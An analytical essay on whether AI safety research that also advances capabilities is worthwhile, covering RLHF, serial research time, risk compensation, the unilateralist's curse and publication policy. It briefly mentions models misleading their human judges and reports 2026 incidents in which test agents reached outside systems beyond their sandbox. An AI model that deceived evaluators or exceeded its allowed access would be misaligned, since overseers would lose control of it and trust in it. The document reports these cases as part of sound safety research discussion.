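Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, preferably without changing capabilities. Ordinary progress already makes models safer in some respects, so they want safety research to produce improvements that wouldn't have happened anyway. They don't specify how large a safety gain would justify a given loss of time.

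One recommendation is to measure a method's effect on both safety and capabilities. The safety score could be resistance to attacks, and the capabilities score could be accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of images for models to classify, or points won in Atari games.

Their worked example is anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs unlike anything the model has learned to handle, so that a person can step in or the system can shut down safely. One common score is the chance that a detector rates a random unusual image as stranger than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 50%. Models that classify ordinary images more accurately also tend to score higher. A researcher could therefore report better anomaly detection just by training a more accurate classifier, which others were going to do anyway.

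Hendrycks and Mazeika plot accuracy and detection scores for a range of models and show that some methods improve detection well beyond the trend, with little change in accuracy. Even a classifier that never made a mistake would score only about 88% on detection if the trend continued.

This test is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to forecast when powerful AI will arrive, but it misses methods that speed up AI without raising accuracy. Christiano points out that companies can't use AI in many products because it is unreliable or confidently says false things. Fixing either problem would make AI more profitable even if scores on ability tests stayed the same. In an online exchange with him, a defender of the strict approach replied that this effect is very small compared with the effect of working directly on capabilities. The defender added that the same worry would count against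 even warning people about AI risk, since warnings also draw attention and money to AI. That is a fair point about most projects, but the example of ChatGPT suggests that the commercial effect isn't always small.

Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study certain safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected problems don't require them, and that safety researchers can use whatever models the rest of the field builds. They are also unconvinced by the argument that a company should race ahead because its motives are good. They doubt any company can count on keeping a large lead, and they argue that even if one could, spending the money on safety research instead might reduce the risk more.

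If what matters is the balance of benefits and harms, it is harder to see why researchers should aim for no side effects at all. The defender answered that people who judge each case on its merits will face pressure from competitors and will want to believe that their own work is good, so a simple rule may lead to better decisions than a correct formula.

Christiano would rather have 10 units of safety progress with 1 unit of capabilities progress than 1 unit of safety progress alone, with units defined so that each takes a similar amount of labour. He would score a project as its safety progress minus X times its capabilities progress. The mixed project then scores 10 − X and the safety-only project scores 1, so the mixed project is better if X is less than 9. But if both teams overstate their safety progress tenfold and measure capabilities progress correctly, the true scores are 1 − X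 and 0.1, and the mixed project is better only if X is less than 0.9. The strict rule therefore makes most sense where safety progress is hard to check.

### Small delays and later catch-up

Christiano thinks that avoiding all safety work that makes AI more useful would mean giving up realistic methods in return for small delays. Many proposals for aligning more advanced systems use the same components as RLHF. A working version lets researchers look for cases in which a model misleads its judges, rather than only argue about whether it would. He also worries that researchers who avoid anything useful will never learn how to make their ideas work in practice.

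If a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored the side effects of their work, Christiano would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Over ten years, 1% is about five weeks. If speeding up AI by a year adds 1 point of risk, five weeks adds 0.1 points, and if a year adds 10 points, five weeks adds 1. A tenth of the field should be able to reduce the risk by more than that, unless it is working on the wrong things. Christiano calls this a rough argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn, and RLHF may be such a case.

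He also argues that faster progress later cancels much of any delay. If companies don't find out this year how useful their models could be, they will find out later, and investment will then grow faster.

If avoiding a technique postpones an investment boom by four weeks, but faster growth afterwards makes up three of them, AI arrives one week later than it would have. There are four more weeks before the boom and three fewer after it. Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen late, when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. If a late week is worth twice as much as an early one, the delay gains four early weeks and loses the equivalent of six, so it does harm. If growth makes up only one week, the loss is equivalent to two early weeks and the delay is worthwhile.

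This argument depends entirely on how much of the delay lasts, and nobody has good evidence about that. Still, it shows why treating every day of speedup as equally harmful can mislead. Christiano doesn't consider bringing the boom forward by a week a major harm of his own work, partly because so few people were working on AI risk in a typical week of 2018.

He doesn't accept every speed-up. He is more sympathetic to critics of laboratories that build bigger models sooner to study their dangers. The speed-up is larger when it is the purpose of the work, and researchers can usually wait until someone else has built such a model. He would also criticize product launches more than research. Well before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant and used it for research with hardly any publicity.

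Researchers may not get to decide whether their work becomes a product, so they can't count on getting the safety benefits of the research while holding back the product. Christiano, for example, had left OpenAI almost two years before it released ChatGPT.

The benefit is also uncertain. Christiano concedes that if training on human evaluations can never align powerful AI, most of the benefits he claims for RLHF aren't real and the case against the research is strong. He thinks the approach has a reasonable chance of working on systems somewhat more capable than people. Someone who thinks it has almost no chance should object to the research even if it brings powerful AI only a few days closer.

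### Would others do the work anyway?

Christiano also thought that other people would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important, which would make the lost time even smaller. Conjecture, an AI safety company, rejects this argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It points out that few researchers work at the forefront of AI, that before ChatGPT they were under little market pressure to find every improvement, and that an idea obvious to one of them may not occur to the others.

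Conjecture gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It says a small circle of people knew about this for a few years before it became widely known. Laboratories then started training models to do it, which made them considerably more capable. If that history is right, publishing even a simple idea can bring its effects forward by years.

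Conjecture also argues that a small step now has large effects later, because AI progress is exponential in its early stages. Exponential growth alone doesn't imply this. If capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 5%, the absolute gap between capabilities with and without the discovery keeps widening. But a 5% gain is always about 26 days' growth, so a dangerous level of capability arrives about 26 days sooner, whether it was two years away or twenty.

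The loss grows with time only if the discovery also raises the rate of growth, for example by setting off an investment race. A lasting 1% increase in the rate brings the dangerous level about a week closer if it was two years away, and about ten weeks closer if it was twenty. So a technique that attracts investors may do more harm than one that improves a model by the same amount but goes unnoticed outside the field.

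Conjecture also disputes the argument about catch-up. It sees no clear line between revealing a model's existing abilities and discovering new ones, and nobody can yet tell which abilities are safe in which model. Christiano's argument depends on the hidden abilities coming to light soon anyway. If some would otherwise have stayed hidden until researchers knew how to control them, revealing them early is a pure loss.

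Finally, Conjecture wants the case for advancing capabilities to be overwhelming before anyone acts on it. Capabilities work brings money and prestige, so people will put more effort into finding arguments for it than against it. This is a good reason to discount such arguments, just as a funder should discount the estimates that look best, but it doesn't justify a ban. If speeding up AI by a year adds 1 point of risk, a project that speeds it up by three days needs to reduce the risk by only about 0.08 points, even if its benefit must be ten times its harm.

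### Research that can't be hurried

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks this way of comparing gains and losses overlooks the scarcity of serial time, the calendar time that a line of research takes however many people join it. He distinguishes work that needs serial time from work that goes faster with more people.

In his simplified model, aligning powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces. People can also work on these in parallel, but nobody can finish any of them faster.

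If powerful AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish the four long pieces. A project that brings powerful AI forward by two years leaves them unfinished, which is fatal even if the project also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares believes that many people who offer two units of alignment progress for one unit of capabilities progress are making this kind of trade.

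The result depends on the deadline being close to the time required. If AI were 40 years away, losing two years would do no harm. If it were 20 years away, the long pieces could not be finished in time anyway, so a speed-up would make no difference. Since nobody knows the date, it makes more sense to spread the probability over many years.

If the arrival date is equally likely to fall at any time between 10 and 40 years from now, there is a 50% chance of having the 25 years that the long pieces need. Losing two years lowers this chance to about 43%, and losing four weeks lowers it by 0.26 percentage points. So in Soares's model with an uncertain date, each year lost lowers the chance by about 3.3 points, which is between the two values in the first table. This is a large loss, but a large enough safety gain could now justify it.

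The parallel work also matters again if it might not get done. Success requires both parts, so a 50% chance of finishing each gives a 25% chance overall. A project that loses four weeks is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing the parallel part by more than about 0.26 percentage points. The parallel gain is worthless, as in Soares's example, only if other people are certain to finish that part without the project's help.

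The remaining assumption is that the 25 years can't be shortened. Soares points to Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, both of which he thinks required someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. He also thinks fields often build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation grows up that can replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, 25 years probably wouldn't be enough.

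Critics pointed out that the examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics. Engineering can speed up a great deal when a country devotes more people and money to it, as happens in wartime. Defenders replied that engineers can divide up the work once they know what they are building, and that nobody yet knows what to build for alignment. Other critics doubted that a full theory is necessary. Practical methods might be enough to align AI systems about as capable as people, and those systems could then help align their successors, provided that each generation is trustworthy enough to work on the next.

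Another question was whether building powerful AI also takes serial time. If it does, and safety researchers speed up only the parts of capabilities research that many people can share, powerful AI may arrive hardly any sooner. Soares assumes the two-year loss in his model, so the model can't show whether ordinary safety research brings powerful AI anywhere near two years closer.

Soares is open to some research that might advance capabilities. He is more positive about theoretical work on how minds and goal-seeking systems function, because he thinks it makes progress on the slow part of the problem. He also expects the people who do it to be more careful about publishing. But he accepts that if unusual research speeds up AI at all, it is more likely to do so by a lot. A 1% chance of losing a year is the same expected loss as losing 3.65 days for certain, so theorists have as much reason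 for caution as researchers whose work is almost certain to have small side effects.

### Is it enough to beat the average?

A more permissive rule is that a project does good if its ratio of safety work to capabilities work is higher than the rest of the world's. If only 3% of AI research is about safety, a project that is half safety and half capabilities passes easily.

Suppose the world does 97 units of capabilities work and 3 units of safety work a year, and powerful AI arrives once capabilities work reaches a certain total. One extra unit of capabilities work then makes powerful AI arrive 1/97 of a year earlier. In that time, the world would have done 3/97, or about 0.03, units of safety work. A project therefore increases the total safety work done before powerful AI arrives if it contributes more than about 0.03 units of safety work for each unit of capabilities work.

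By this calculation, a project with 10 units of safety work and 90 units of capabilities work produces a net gain of about 7 units of safety. This result is suspicious, because a company could use the same reasoning to justify a very large capabilities programme by adding a modest safety team.

Critics objected that the average AI project may itself be harmful, in which case a project can beat the average and still make the world less safe. The rule avoids this conclusion only by assuming that the lost time would have been useful for nothing except safety research, which makes the average project exactly neutral.

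But governments could also have used that time to pass laws, and companies to improve their security. If those uses are worth another 0.2 units of safety for each unit of capabilities, the average project, with 3 units of safety and 97 of capabilities, has a net effect of about −19. The project with 10 units of safety and 90 of capabilities does less harm, at about −11. A project with 50 units of each has a net effect of about +38.

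The share of safety research may also rise as the danger becomes obvious. If the lost time comes from a later period in which a fifth of AI research is about safety, each unit of capabilities research removes 0.25 units of safety research. The project with 90 units of capabilities research then removes 22.5 units of safety research and adds only 10.

The project split equally remains worthwhile under all these assumptions. The rule is therefore a reasonable defence for work that is mostly about safety, as long as the researchers have counted honestly, but a poor one for a laboratory that spends nine-tenths of its effort on capabilities. No ratio justifies a project if its safety work is useless or produces only warnings that everybody ignores.

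### When developers respond by taking more risk

The analysis so far counts a safety gain in full once somebody achieves it. But people often respond to better protection by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. An AI developer could do the same by releasing a more capable system whenever safety research makes it confident enough to do so.

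Philip Trammell, also an economist, has a simple model of this with a single developer. Outside researchers do an amount S of safety work, and the developer then chooses how capable a system to release, which is C. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is:

chance of survival = e^(−C/S)

The chance that everyone survives is 100% if C is zero and falls as C rises, but it falls more slowly with more safety work, S. To the developer, a catastrophe is worth zero, a world without the AI system is worth k, and a world with the system in which everyone survives is worth C + k. The developer chooses the C that gives the highest expected value. That C is S − k if S is greater than k, and zero otherwise.

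The table below shows the results for k = 1. The last column also caps C at 1, to represent a developer that can't build anything more capable or would gain nothing by doing so.

| Safety work (S) | Capabilities chosen (C), no limit | Chance of survival, no limit | Chance of survival, C limited to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

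When S is 1, AI is so dangerous that the developer doesn't release it, so everyone is safe. More safety work makes a release worthwhile, which lowers the chance of survival. Without a limit on capabilities (C), that chance keeps falling as safety work continues, because the developer adds enough capabilities to more than cancel the safety gain. With a limit, further safety work eventually raises the chance of survival.

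Aeroplanes seem to have followed the second pattern. If they were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first machines, hardly anyone would fly, so very few people would die in crashes. Once planes were safe enough for ordinary travel, further improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers had little to gain from pilots flying recklessly.

Mistaken confidence can make the problem worse. Suppose S is 2 but the developer believes S is 4, perhaps because the developer relies on benchmarks that mostly track capabilities. Without a limit, the developer chooses a C of 3 and the chance of survival is 22%. With a correct belief, it would have been 61%.

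Trammell chose the formula because it is easy to work with, and he doesn't claim the effect is large for AI. Studies of racing drivers have found strong risk compensation, but many studies in other areas have found little or none. In his model, safety work is most likely to backfire when a developer is holding back a lot, because a safer system would then tempt it to go much further. One critic replied that AI developers weren't showing much restraint, so they had little of it left to abandon and safety research was simply good.

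That reply is weaker now, because Anthropic's pause after its test incidents shows that safety concerns sometimes hold back at least one leading developer. Research that relieves those concerns will sometimes let work resume sooner without making the world safer. The controls that let Anthropic resume may still have been worthwhile, since a developer under commercial pressure might have resumed without them.

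Risk compensation affects some kinds of safety work more than others. A better safeguard lets a developer build more capable AI at the same risk. An evaluation that uncovers an unexpected danger gives the developer a reason to stop, and a legal limit on capabilities prevents it from using the whole safety gain to increase them. With S at 4 and a legal limit of 1 on C, for example, the chance of survival in the model is 78% instead of 47%. A funder that worries about this effect has reason to prefer evaluations and work on regulation, other things being equal.

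### How much is a year of restraint worth?

All these arguments depend on what researchers and governments would do with extra time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing would make technical safety research less likely to succeed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every intellectual field. A country or company races if it treats beating its rivals to AGI as more important than almost anything else. It then puts speed ahead of careful development, and society has less time to adapt.

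If they are right, a safety project that intensifies a race does harm beyond the days lost, because it also makes the remaining days less useful. A project that speeds up AI by three days therefore does much more harm if it does so by prompting a rival to hurry than if it leaves the competition unaffected.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give the opposing case, that alignment research advances mainly when AI does. Researchers need powerful systems to study because findings from weaker ones may not carry over, and the powerful systems may be able to do some of the research. Delaying AI would then delay safety research too. If a year's delay would be worth 1 point with safety research at full speed, it would be worth about 0.2 points if four-fifths of that research had to wait for better models. The loss from three fewer days would then be less than 0.002 points.

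Another rough valuation came from a participant in the debate over Soares's model, who guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding in outline how to build AGI and having AI far beyond human ability could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. At the upper figure, shortening a four-year period by four weeks would lose about 0.03% of that value, and shortening a one-year period by the same amount would lose about 0.12%. On this view, time becomes more valuable as the period gets shorter, so a speed-up that was tolerable when people expected a slow transition may not be if they come to expect a fast one.

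The heads of the leading laboratories now say publicly that time is valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as arguing that democratic countries should develop AGI before authoritarian ones. In September 2026, Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

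Amodei and Altman run companies that could lose revenue by slowing down, which makes their statements more credible than the same words from an outsider. But a slowdown that applied to everyone could also protect the companies already in front, and Anthropic committed on its own to admitting evaluators, not to slowing down. The proposals also include no estimate of how much risk a year's delay would remove. Someone could support them while believing that it would remove 1 percentage point or 10. A project that brings AI four weeks closer would need a 7.7% chance of success to be justified at the first value and a 77% chance at the second.

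## Who should decide, and under what rules?

The researcher who proposes a project is usually the first to estimate its value. Suppose the break-even probability is 0.45% and the evidence fits any chance of success from 0.1% to 2%. The researcher can then justify going ahead or giving up by choosing an estimate in that range, and it may be years before anyone can tell whether the estimate was right.

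Researchers may overrate the benefits of their own work. Success brings them publications, money and status, while the side effects fall mostly on patients or the public. In the debate over Soares's model of serial time, one commenter observed that most of the ways a project could help align AI haven't happened yet. People can therefore reach any conclusion about its overall effect, and they will tend to conclude that their own work is good.

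Outsiders may not see how someone could reuse a new training technique, or why it is safer than it looks, so it makes sense for the researcher to supply the facts and for somebody with nothing to gain to make the judgement. Even if every researcher were unbiased, there would still be a problem when several teams could do the same project.

### One optimist is enough

Suppose five teams could each carry out a harmful project, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. With N teams that each have a chance e of making this mistake, the formula is:

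chance that someone goes ahead = 1 − (1 − e)^N

With 20 teams the chance is 88%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides, so harmful projects happen too often. Both this and the optimizer's curse arise because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high.

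In their model, each team's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a team approves the project when its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five teams, the chance that at least one approves is 58%. That chance falls to 11% if the true value is −2 and rises to 93% if it is −0.2. So the curse rarely lets through very harmful projects, but it lets through nearly all the slightly harmful ones. Each of these does little damage, but the total can be large.

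Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. Research funding can work this way too, since a fifth foundation may fund a proposal that four others rejected as harmful.

### Talking, adjusting and deferring

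The simplest remedy is for the teams to share their evidence and reasoning. This may not end the disagreement, and it is self-defeating if the evidence itself is dangerous.

A team can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision makes a difference only if every other team has held back, so it should ask how good the project would look if everyone else thought it was a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high a team's estimate should be before it goes ahead, assuming that projects are worth nothing on average and their true values vary as much as the errors in teams' estimates. A team acting alone should go ahead if its estimate is above zero. With two teams, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1. Few people could do this calculation for a real project, but the more groups that could have gone ahead and haven't, the stronger a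 team's own case needs to be.

The last remedy is for people to keep their own opinions but let the group decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action, because one person is as likely to underestimate the value of acting as to overestimate it. A majority vote is better, since it also protects against one person's bad judgement. If a vote is impractical, each team can ask itself whether a majority would approve. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974 when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

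It is harder to say who should vote. A vote among those able to carry out the project leaves out people who decided long ago that it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means to do it. For example, a vote among leading AI laboratories would exclude researchers who refused to work for one. It would also exclude nearly everyone who would bear the harm.

### When anyone can say no

Giving each reviewer a veto creates the opposite problem. If five reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. The table shows the effect of requiring more votes for approval, if each reviewer judges independently and is wrong 10% of the time.

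| Votes needed out of five | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The best voting rule depends on how much worse it is to wrongly approve a project than to wrongly block one. If good and harmful proposals are equally common, requiring four of five votes is better than requiring three only if wrongful approval is more than nine times as bad. Requiring all five, which gives each voter a veto, is best only if it is more than 729 times as bad. A veto can therefore make sense for research that might start a pandemic, but a simple majority is much better if a good project is worth +1.1 and a harmful one −0.7.

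The low error rates depend on reviewers judging independently. Five reviewers from the same field may share a false hope, and then their five votes are little more reliable than one. A funder may still back a project that only one reviewer likes if the reviewers disagree about whether it will work, but one reviewer's support should not be enough if they disagree about how much it will hurt other people.

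### Is the curse a good thing?

In the 2013 version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admitted that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, an implication they called embarrassing. The 2016 version instead discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret.

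*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses such cases to argue against a general rule of deferring to the group. People already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to their friends and the threat of losing funding or promotion, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. The post advises anyone who wants to stop a project to argue about its specific harms instead.

Bostrom and his co-authors accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. They suspect, though, that people remember the successes better than the failures. Because modern science rewards originality and being first, they think the old pressure to conform may be weak or absent there.

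The warning about the unilateralist's curse is more useful for publication than for funding. Grant panels already tend to mark down very novel proposals, as Boudreau and colleagues found, so adding more vetoes would worsen that bias. But researchers build their careers on publishing, and a single author can post a result online.

The 2013 paper also warned that a norm of deferring to the group helps powerful groups to coordinate. Its example was a cartel of mafia bosses, which society would prefer to see break up. An agreement among a few AI companies about what to keep secret could protect the public, or it could protect the companies from competitors and critics. Outsiders would need some access to know which of these it was doing.

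### Comparing the procedures

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a low-effort procedure in which authors fill in an X-Risk Sheet and attach it to their paper. Eight of its 15 questions concern the work's long-term effect on advanced AI, six concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for anything else. In one question, authors must name a way their work could speed up general capabilities or the onset of existential risks. In another, they say whether the skill they are improving correlates with general intelligence or education in people, which would suggest that the work improves general capabilities.

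Their examples show both the value of the sheet and its main weakness. One covers *Jiminy Cricket*, a set of 25 text-based games for testing whether AI agents behave morally, which Hendrycks and Mazeika helped to create. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the team had modified a popular software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. The sheet lists this as a contribution to capabilities, but the authors left the box for capabilities work unticked because other tools already offered similar speed-ups, which made the effect small. They are probably right, but they were judging a side effect of their own work.

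Having someone outside the team answer the question about hastening capabilities would be an easy improvement. A sheet attached to a finished paper also comes too late to influence the research.

Outside review before funding comes early enough to stop harmful projects, but it helps only if it is accurate and fast enough. Suppose a funder receives ten proposals, five worth +1.1 each and five worth −0.7 each. Funding them all is worth +2.0. A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time raises this to about +4.6, while one who is wrong 40% of the time lowers it to +1.9. Delay reduces the value of review further. If each good project has an expected benefit of 2 and each bad one 0.2, even the better reviewer is worse than no review once the wait reduces the projects' benefit by more than about 29%.

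A pilot can limit the harm when a project's prospects are unclear, provided the funder and the team agree in advance on the conditions for stopping. Someone outside the team should decide whether those conditions have been met, because people who have spent a year on an idea will usually find a reason to continue.

Redesign should come before all of these. A change that lowers the harm without reducing the benefit improves the project, whatever one thinks about risk aversion or tiny probabilities. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest replacing training on user preferences, which has a side effect on capabilities, with training on more lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. *Jiminy Cricket* largely reused existing games, so it gave capabilities researchers few new ones to train on.

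| Procedure | What it catches best | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Risk Sheet | Side effects the authors hadn't thought about | Harms the authors play down | A little of the authors' time |
| Outside review | Overoptimistic estimates | Harms that emerge during the work | Delay and wrongly rejected projects |
| Pilot with a stopping rule | Methods that clearly fail | Harm from the idea becoming known | Time, and some of the harm |
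| Redesign | Harm the project can do without | Harm that is inseparable from the benefit | Effort, and sometimes a weaker result |

For most projects with small harms, a redesign and a short sheet checked by an outsider are probably enough. Full review makes more sense when the possible harm is large or the team and the outsider disagree about it.

### Publishing is a separate decision

When the harm comes from other people using a result, most of it occurs only if the result gets out. A team can therefore do the research and decide later whether to publish everything, publish without the code, share the result with a few trusted groups or keep it private. Publication is the hardest of these choices to reverse.

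In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that the question has no general answer, and that the decision depends mainly on how easily a finding advances alignment compared with how easily it advances capabilities.

Several commenters thought this was too cautious. One argued that publishing must help safety in relative terms because so few people work on interpretability and so many on capabilities. But this doesn't follow from the sizes of the fields alone. If a finding made everyone in both fields 1% more productive, the larger field would gain more in total, and the ratio between the two would stay the same. Publishing improves the ratio only if the finding is more useful to safety researchers than to capabilities researchers, which is plausible for much of this work.

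Another commenter expected the two uses to remain inseparable. They wanted tools that would let a person work out how a game-playing AI such as AlphaGo chooses its moves and rewrite it by hand as an ordinary program. Anyone who understood a system that well could also improve it. On this view, current interpretability research is safe to publish mostly because it isn't yet good enough to help with anything.

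That argument is a reason to tighten publication rules as the research improves. Soares takes a similar position. He supports interpretability research but wants researchers to keep it closed once it could significantly advance the most capable systems. He would like them to share it freely within a network of people from different organisations who have promised not to use it to advance those systems.

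*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about the H3 architecture, argues that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished, although its author doubts that H3 itself will bring advanced AI much closer. A commenter replied that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much, because papers like it had always existed. Some researchers even see better models as the purpose of interpretability research. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field partly on the grounds that studying attention has led to fundamental improvements, and calls for more methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement.

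The best argument for openness is that tools improve when many people use them. In a passage quoted in the debate, one writer compares interpretability tools to cars and to the free software libraries that AI researchers use, which became good because thousands of people used them, complained and made small changes. The writer would prefer a world in which capabilities are six months further ahead but everyone can easily inspect their models. If a year's delay removes 1 percentage point of risk, being six months further ahead adds half a point, which widespread inspection might well offset. If a year's delay removes 10 points, the tools would have to cut the risk by 5 points, which is a lot to expect when developers are free to ignore them.

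Suppose sharing a result within a closed group keeps half the benefit of publication and causes a tenth of the harm. Sharing it this way is then better than full publication if the harm of publishing would be more than about 56% of the benefit. But a closed group is also subject to the unilateralist's curse. If each of 50 members has an independent 2% chance of passing the result on outside the group, the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

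### What organisations do

Soares's institute, MIRI, adopted an unusually strict policy. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that it would share less of its research by default, and its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) describes this as defaulting to nondisclosure on new results. New findings would stay inside the institute unless somebody made a specific case for releasing them. Such a default matters most for small harms, because hardly anyone will bother to argue for withholding a paper that might make AI arrive a day sooner.

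The policy also kept useful work from other safety researchers and made mistakes harder to correct. At the end of 2020, MIRI said it was moving away from the research it had been keeping private, because progress had been disappointing. Outsiders can't tell whether open criticism would have exposed the problems sooner, or whether secrecy prevented any harm.

Larger laboratories decide case by case whether to publish, and safety is only one of their considerations. According to Delaney and colleagues, they may also worry about rivals and foreign governments, or simply not want to write a paper. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers to protect its competitive position. An embargo like this delays the spread of new capabilities, but the company can still use them, so it only partly protects the public.

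Interpretability research has stayed fairly open. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets out the field's unsolved questions, and its authors include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several independent groups. Anthropic also released free software in 2025 that lets outsiders trace some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. These choices suggest that the companies think the benefits of wider use outweigh the advantage it gives competitors, at least for the methods they have released.

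Organisations have also published their failures. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic described how their test agents had reached outside systems in 2026. Such reports help other evaluators avoid the same mistakes and do little to make models more capable, so publishing them is much easier to justify than publishing a new training method.

### What dangerous-pathogen review can teach

Some biologists make viruses or bacteria more dangerous to learn how outbreaks might begin, which carries a small risk of causing a pandemic. From 2017, the US health department had a panel to review such proposals before funding them. The panel considered whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, whether the laboratory could do the work safely, and how the researchers planned to communicate the results.

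The panel saw only a handful of projects, partly because the agency that wanted to fund the research also decided which proposals to send to the panel. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace it. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

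The order covers seven kinds of result, including making a pathogen more transmissible and helping it resist treatment. Categories this broad also include ordinary research. *Science* reported in July 2025 that the National Institutes of Health had suspended dozens of pathogen studies, some of them on tuberculosis. A long suspension may be worth accepting to avoid a pandemic, but if the worst likely result of the research is losing a few days of preparation for advanced AI, a suspension could easily do more harm than the research.

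Several parts of the older review carry over to research with frequent small harms. Reviewers can look for a safer method first and agree on a publication plan before the work starts. Someone other than the project's sponsor should choose which proposals need a closer look. Heavy penalties carry over less well because they give researchers a reason to hide small side effects that a funder needs to know about.

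Pathogen review also lacks the running total needed to track small harms, because a panel that meets to prevent a disaster considers one project at a time. A safety funder could instead cap the total amount by which its grants bring AI forward at, say, 20 days a year. Staff would make a quick estimate for each grant and send anything above two days to outside reviewers. The estimates would be rough, but if a few techniques like RLHF cause most of the speed-up, the estimates only need to be good enough to identify those techniques. This may be possible, since Habryka saw the problem with RLHF early.
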